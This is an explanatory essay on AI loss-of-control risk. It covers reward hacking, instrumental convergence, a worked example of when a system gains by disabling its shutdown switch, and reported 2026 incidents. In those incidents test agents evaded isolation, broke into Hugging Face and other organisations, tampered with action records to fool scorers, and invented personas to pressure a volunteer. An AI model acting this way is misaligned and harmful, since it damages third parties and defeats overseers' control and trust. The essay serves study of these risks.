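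*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) uses this definition and bases its emergency framework on the difference between "extremely costly" and "impossible". Even an irreversible loss of control would not necessarily cause extinction. It might leave people alive but powerless indefinitely, which would be existential in Bostrom's sense if humanity lost most of its potential as a result.

Other definitions of loss of control have different thresholds. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes the European Union's code of practice for AI developers, whose definition covers any risk from people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, found that some definitions include failures that already occur, while others cover only far more advanced AI. Its own scale runs from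 "deviation" through "bounded" to "strict" loss of control. People who agree about what has happened can therefore still disagree about whether AI has already escaped human control.

Not every loss of control is an accident. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a system might undermine control because someone designed it to, or because a technical fault produced behaviour nobody intended. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that people might deliberately release highly autonomous systems. It is harder to decide whether a loss of control is an accident when a developer wanted an obedient system but produced one that does not obey.

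### From a training signal to the wrong goal

The goals of a modern AI system come from its training, not from code that programmers write. In reinforcement learning, the system attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and the training procedure makes behavior that earned a high score more likely next time. The score is a proxy for what the developers want and rarely matches it exactly.

About a decade ago, OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for hitting targets along the course. The program learned to circle and hit the same few targets instead of finishing the race, because the score rewarded the wrong thing. A system can also learn the wrong goal from a score that seems right. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues described a program trained to collect a coin at the far end of each level of a game. When they moved the coin, the program often ran past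 it to the end, because reaching the end had earned just as many points in training as getting the coin.

Words such as "goal" and "believe" are shorthand for patterns in what a system does and in the reasoning it writes out as it works. Using them doesn't imply that the system has experiences.

Training can teach a system to cheat if cheating is rewarded more often than honest work. Suppose, for illustration, that honest attempts at a task succeed 10 per cent of the time. A cheat works half the time, and graders catch 60 per cent of cheats. Cheating then earns a reward 20 per cent of the time (0.5 × 0.4), twice as often as honest work. Graders would have to catch at least 80 per cent of cheats to remove the advantage.

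Impossible tasks make the problem worse because honest work on them never earns a reward, so the system gains by cheating if graders miss even one cheat in a thousand. One remedy is to reward the system for correctly reporting that it cannot do the task. If such a report earned a tenth of the full reward, graders would again need to catch only 80 per cent of the cheats.

### Why the same mismatch matters more in a capable system

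A boat going in circles harms nobody. The argument that a wrong goal could be dangerous starts from the observation that some things help with almost any goal, including money, computing power, access to other machines and staying switched on. Systems with very different goals would therefore have reason to seek the same things. Bostrom calls this "instrumental convergence", and it doesn't require a system to be hostile or to fear death.

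Suppose a system has a 90 per cent chance of finishing its task if it keeps running, but its operators have a 30 per cent chance of switching it off first. If it leaves the switch alone, it will finish 0.7 × 0.9, or 63 per cent, of the time. Suppose it can also try to disable the switch, and that the operators will certainly shut it down if the attempt fails. If the attempt works with probability *s*, the system will finish with probability

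0.9 × s

which is more than 63 per cent only if *s* is above 0.7. A weak system that would succeed one time in five does better by leaving the switch alone. A system that would succeed 95 times in 100 raises its chance of finishing to about 86 per cent by disabling it. Both have the same goal, and only their ability differs.

This makes good behaviour hard to interpret. The weak system looks obedient in every test, and developers might conclude that a stronger version trained the same way would be obedient too. Bostrom coined the term "treacherous turn" for the moment when a system that cooperated while weak stops cooperating. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists it as one of three main misalignment risks, alongside self-improvement and "specification gaming", which is the kind of error the boat made.

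The calculation leaves out any learned reluctance to disobey. If training made disobedience count as a loss of 0.3 on the same scale, even certain success would be worth only 0.6, and the system would leave the switch alone. To interfere with the switch, the system must also have information about it, plan several steps ahead and give the outcome enough weight to act. The danger therefore depends on whether developers can teach restraint as reliably as skill, and the argument alone is not enough to determine that.

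### An accident that resists correction

This kind of loss of control begins as an accident, because the developers did not intend the system to have the goal it learned. The system's later behavior may look more like an attack. A farmer whose bull gets loose has had an accident, even if the bull charges everyone who tries to catch it. A capable AI system could be much harder to recover than a bull, because it might learn how its operators plan to regain control.

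The people responsible therefore need two kinds of protection. Better training and testing, like ordinary accident prevention, reduce the chance that a system has a wrong goal. But once a system is looking for a way around a barrier, engineers cannot treat the barrier's flaws as random. If each of 1,200 programs has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a gap, the chance that at least one finds it is about 70 per cent, and if that program can share it with the others, they can all use it. The barrier therefore has to withstand an adversary that adapts, even though nobody intended to create one.

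Until recently, this debate was mostly about hypothetical machines. In the summer of 2026, two AI companies and a government institute reported that AI systems had attacked real organisations or people while trying to complete tests.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The largest case happened at OpenAI in July 2026. The company was testing how well AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by using software tools, could hack. Each agent had to exploit a known flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden piece of data as proof. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the agents' full ability, and had tried to isolate them from the internet and from one another.

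The agents got around both restrictions. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. Around 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is public.

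OpenAI's technical report says the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained passwords and other credentials, and copied four private collections of code along with limited internal data. Its own customers' data was unaffected. The intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI noticed suspicious activity in its own systems only on 19 July.

The agents were trying to get a passing score. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that came up on the message board. The two accounts differ slightly on what the agents were looking for. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives looking up solutions online as a primary cause of the attack. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Many already had the right answer, so the attack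 gained them nothing, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had got it.

OpenAI also traced some of this behaviour to training. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a reward, which made such behaviour more likely. OpenAI searched its records and found that this kind of probing had become more common during one of the training runs behind the research model. This is close to a direct observation of the first steps in the argument about wrong goals.

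Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes OpenAI's failure to act on several warnings. An agent left the first note for other agents on 12 May. In late May, a team at OpenAI saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to a similar finding, and they advised that there was no need to stop the test. After an outage in early July, engineers rebuilt the affected service and testing resumed, but the leaders handling the problem did not know what the message board meant. In 1980, NORAD's officers could compare a warning with other sensors within minutes, whereas the people at OpenAI who had seen the evidence were on different teams from those who could have used it.

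METR's inquiry is valuable because its staff did not work for OpenAI, but it had limits. Three investigators spent six days on site, and OpenAI could remove confidential details from their report. The records were so long that the investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read them. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, and made mistakes that took time to notice. The investigators did not examine how the behaviour had arisen in training or whether the agents they were investigating would have done something worse in other circumstances.

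### Anthropic's and AISI's tests

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. The company reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but Anthropic and a testing partner had misunderstood each other and left the connection open.

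The *Incident Report* (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, describes an agent that tried to add malicious code to a public software project. The agent invented several people and used them to press a volunteer to approve the change, but the volunteer refused. AISI had opened the agent's internet connection on purpose, so that its tests would show what a capable attacker could do.

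| | Scale | Internet access | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | About 1,200 agents used the message board; about 700 joined the attack | Restricted, but agents got around the controls | Credentials, private code and limited internal data taken from Hugging Face |
| Anthropic | 6 of 141,006 test runs led to breaches | Open by mistake | Unauthorised access to three organisations, including a database with several hundred rows of live data; malicious code ran on 15 real systems |
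| AISI | 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 test runs | Open on purpose | Limited effects in contained circumstances; no real-world harm identified |

These figures don't measure how often AI agents misbehave. Anthropic's comes to about 1 run in 23,500 and AISI's to about 1 in 12, but Anthropic counted successful break-ins and AISI counted attempts, most of which failed. AISI's ten cases were also not independent, since one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. Even so, the models seem to differ. Nine of AISI's 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5 went out of bounds, compared with one of 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol.

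### Faulty tests or faulty goals?

Anthropic argued that its incidents were closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, meaning that the models' goals were roughly right but the test was badly set up. One way to judge this claim is to ask what a conscientious security expert would have done with the same instructions and information.

An expert whose employer said that everything on the network was fictional might well have attacked a real company by mistake, so much of what the Claude models did points to a faulty test. But the expert would have stopped on realising that the company was real. Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that its target was real in all four of its runs, but did not stop in any of them. Mythos 5 noted early on that its plan would be wrong on the real internet, then convinced itself that it was in a simulation. Only the newest of the three models stopped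 when it found evidence that its target was real. Anthropic hopes this means that behaviour improves as models improve, but warns that three uncontrolled cases cannot establish it.

AISI's case is mixed. Its staff had not told the agents to leave real people alone, though most experts would not need to be told not to deceive a stranger. Some instructions wrongly implied that there was no legitimate solution, but agents also broke the rules in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task properly. AISI could not say how far the agents understood that the people were real.

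The impossible tasks at OpenAI were a fault in the test and the weak isolation was a fault in security, but neither explains why agents carried on after writing that the attack was outside their task. Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent soon joined in. A few refused, and one called the attack "clearly unethical". According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company concluded that alignment had failed as much as security.

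This was misalignment because the agents pursued a passing score, while OpenAI wanted to know whether they could solve the task. But the misalignment was narrow. METR found that some agents tampered with the records of their own actions, and whenever they gave a reason, it was to fool the automatic scorer, not the people at OpenAI. Anthropic saw no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own.

The evidence on instrumental convergence is mixed. Some of OpenAI's agents collected credentials and access because these might be useful later, much as the argument predicts. Others volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own chance of passing, because the results would help the group. An agent with a strong drive to preserve itself would not have done that, but a group whose members make such sacrifices could be harder to stop.

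### How far this was from an existential catastrophe

None of these incidents came near an existential outcome, or even met the *International AI Safety Report*'s definition of loss of control. AISI stopped its tests within about an hour of finding the problem. OpenAI took longer and delayed other work, but it shut down the research model and locked away the files needed to run it. No one reported injuries, and the attack on Hugging Face had already faded when many of the agents' runs ended.

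To cause an existential catastrophe, a system would have to keep running after its developers tried to stop it, which probably means copying itself to computers they do not control. It would then have to support itself, survive a determined response from governments and companies, and have a reason and the ability to kill or permanently disempower people. The agents in these tests broke into other organisations' computers, but that is an early step, and Anthropic says none of its models copied itself elsewhere or deliberately tried to escape. Researchers now test for some of the later steps separately. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists autonomous replication and resistance to shutdown among the abilities to watch.

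The incidents also happened in an unusual setting, where people had told AI systems to attack computers and had turned off some of the protections in customers' versions. OpenAI later found that the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT could make its agents more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in the same kind of test. It also says its existing monitoring, which was not running on these tests, would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in. Both claims are OpenAI's own, made after the event, but they suggest ordinary precautions would have helped a great deal.

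### Is it still an unseen risk?

The leading developers are now well aware of this danger, so for them it is no longer the unseen risk that Cotton-Barratt and colleagues called it in 2020. OpenAI called the July break-in a "warning shot" and wrote that its models were approaching abilities that could allow a real loss of control.

Losing control of an AI system is now an accident risk that people foresee but do not intend, and competition adds pressure. As with mirror bacteria and CFCs, knowing about the danger makes it harder to excuse the next failure as bad luck.

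However, a developer who knows that training can produce a wrong goal may not know whether it has done so in a particular model. The details can surprise even people who expect trouble. AISI, for example, had decided that open internet access was an acceptable risk with earlier models, and did not reconsider quickly enough as the models improved.

### Losing control without a failure

So far, losing control has meant that a particular system goes wrong. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) contrasts such "decisive" risks with "accumulative" ones, which build up gradually. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, describes in detail how risks could build up this way even if every AI system did what its owner asked. David Krueger, a co-author, had earlier objected to calling AI catastrophes accidents.

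Its starting point is that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials who could refuse to cooperate. If AI did most of this work more cheaply, people would have less bargaining power. A government that drew most of its revenue from automated companies might listen to them more than to its citizens. Those companies could then press for rules that spread automation further, and media written mostly by AI might make the change seem natural. Each decision to hand a task over to AI could be sensible for whoever made it.

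A gradual loss of control over AI systems isn't an accident in the ordinary sense, because no single event marks it. Suppose that each year people lose the ability to take back from AI systems 5 per cent of the important tasks they could still take back the year before. Half of the tasks would be beyond recovery after about 14 years and more than nine-tenths after 50, yet no single year would look like a disaster. Such a loss is closest to a latent risk while people fail to notice it, and to a commons risk if they notice and carry on.

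There is some evidence for small steps of this kind. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which doctors became about 6 per cent worse at detecting tumours on their own after three months of working with AI. In an experiment with 2,784 people, participants were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. Some researchers fear that fading skills will leave people unable to supervise AI in critical industries. But the report calls it highly speculative that such losses could add up to a wider social change, and nobody has a good way to measure such a change.

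The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* considers gradual loss of control more likely than sudden loss. Gradual loss may also be easier to reverse, at least early on, because voters and regulators have years to object. For gradual disempowerment to be existential, people would have to lose the ability to reverse it before enough of them wanted to. Kulveit and colleagues explain how that could happen, but not how likely it is.

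### The case that AI is a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case against treating AI as an existential threat in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They accept that AI may change the world as much as electricity did, but expect this to take decades, because organisations are slow to adopt new tools where mistakes have serious consequences. They also argue that any system, however clever, can do only what its access to money, machines and people allows, and that people decide how much access to give it.

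On this view, engineers can protect people from AI without giving every model perfect goals. They can limit access, keep records, check work and install automatic cut-offs, as they already do to guard against unreliable machines and dishonest employees. Narayanan and Kapoor consider catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of the AI risks they discuss. They argue that a system that misunderstood its instructions badly enough to threaten humanity would probably have failed at many smaller tasks first, and no sensible company would put it in charge of anything important. They also fear that restricting AI to a few trusted developers would create single points of failure, so they prefer policies that make society more resilient.

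Much of what happened in 2026 supports them. Ordinary faults such as a misconfigured connection, a missing monitor and an alert that reached the wrong people explain much of the damage, and ordinary defences limited it. A volunteer refused the malicious code in AISI's test, and a public software library automatically removed the malicious package that Mythos 5 had published. Despite its skill, Mythos 5 tried several ways to get money for a phone number and failed.

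The Hugging Face incident is harder for Narayanan and Kapoor to explain. Nobody had put the agents in charge of anything or given them access to the company's servers. The agents took that access, so the slow pace at which businesses adopt AI offered no protection. Access limits are still the right remedy, but they have to hold against the systems they are meant to limit. The ForecastBench results also cast doubt on their prediction that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting world events. The results suggest that AI may soon match the best human forecasters. That would not refute the prediction, but AI could then improve only slightly before the prediction failed.

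Other sceptics reject the idea that an AI system would seek power. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argued in *Scientific American* in 2019 that animals seek dominance because evolution gave them a drive to survive, which machines lack unless someone builds it in. This is a good argument against the vengeful robots of films, but a weaker one against instrumental convergence, the idea that a system could seek power because power helps it complete an ordinary task. OpenAI's agents had no evolved drive, yet they seized credentials for a task. That task would soon end, however, and it is still unknown whether training will produce systems with lasting aims.

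*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also addresses the objections that AI is "just software" and has no body. A program can act in the physical world by paying, persuading or deceiving people, and AISI's agent tried to do this. It failed against one careful volunteer, so a system would have to be far more capable to overcome a whole society.

The incidents seem unlikely to have been a stunt to advertise how powerful the new models were, though some commentators wondered whether they were, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. AI companies do gain from looking powerful. But Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, four days before OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own agents, and METR read the agents' records independently. AISI, which published an embarrassing account of its own mistakes, is a public institute with no model to sell.

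The most important disagreement is about whether institutions will get warnings and act on them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect small failures to come first and institutions to respond. At OpenAI, small failures occurred in May and June and staff saw some of them, but the company did not properly tighten its controls until agents had broken into another business. That was a poor response by the standards of aviation, though quick compared with the 13 years between the first warning about CFCs and the Montreal Protocol. Their expectation would be wrong for a system able to hide its faults until it could no longer be stopped. No such system is known to exist, and the agents of July 2026 wrote their intentions in plain language that investigators could read.
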